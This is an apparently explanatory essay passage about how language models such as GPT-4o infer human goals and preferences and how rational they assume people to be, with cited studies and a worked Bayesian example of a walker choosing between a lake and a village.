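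Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict which gambles people would choose. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and 0.61 with the model's predictions. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions matched the rule much less closely (a correlation of 0.28), but they also matched people's choices less well. For monkeys, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to how the human participants had behaved.

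A second test went in the other direction, from choices to preferences. Someone picks one group of sweets over others, and an observer judges how strongly this suggests that she likes a particular sweet. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Both rankings also correlated closely with that of a model that assumes she chooses rationally (0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for people). So GPT-4o infers preferences much as people do, and people, too, seem to expect others to be more rational than they are.

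People easily recognised a bungled plan in the gem maze, but there the mistake was obvious because the agent was stuck in front of a locked door. Choosing between sweets leaves little room for a visible mistake. People may assume that others are acting sensibly until something goes wrong. So agreement with human observers, which Zhi-Xuan and Alanqary and their colleagues used as their main test, is a good standard for a machine that should understand others as people do, but a weaker one for finding out what someone actually wants.

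People can also think hard about a choice without maximizing their average payout. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 may have decided after careful thought that she doesn't want to risk going home with nothing. In that case, a model that predicts she will gamble has misjudged what she values, but may be right about how hard she thought. Liu and colleagues' results therefore show that the models expected the wrong choices, but don't by themselves show that the models overestimated deliberation.

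There is some evidence about newer models, but it addresses slightly different questions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models a large set of experiments from economics and psychology designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models responded more like people in tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave the rational answer in tasks about forming beliefs. These results concern the models' own choices, and a model that chooses as people do may still predict people's choices wrongly. More directly relevant is a study that Priyadarshini reports in *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, in which such models overestimated how rational people would be in strategic situations. The tendency that Liu and colleagues found may well persist, but their figures come from models that are now several generations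 old.

### Combining words with actions

An assistant can usually draw on a person's request as well as her actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying and colleagues, combines the two kinds of evidence. Its program lists the goals a person might have and the plans that would achieve them. An inverse planner estimates how well each plan explains what the person has done, and a language model estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to say what she said. In tests, the combination identified goals more accurately than a planner that ignored the words, and was more helpful than a language model alone.

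Words can make up for an uninformative action. At the fork with shallow planners, turning left made the lake 63% likely. Suppose the walker also says "bring a towel", as 80% of people bound for the lake would and 10% of those bound for the village. The probability that she wants the lake rises to

(0.63 × 0.8) / (0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.1) = 0.93

Most commercial assistants have no separate planner of this kind. A language model takes in the request, the earlier conversation and any files or actions available to it, and directly produces a reply or an action. That computation includes its inference about the user's goal and its assumptions about how much she has thought, and neither is easy to inspect.

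Those assumptions can matter even when the goal is plain. Suppose the walker asks her phone for the way to the lake two hours before sunset, though the round trip takes three. An assistant that expects her to have thought of everything will conclude that she doesn't mind the dark and give her directions. One that expects people to act without thinking might send her to the village for her own good. Her request would be the same whether or not she had considered the dark. If the assistant gives her the directions and mentions when the sun sets, she can change her mind if she had overlooked it, and she loses nothing if she hadn't.
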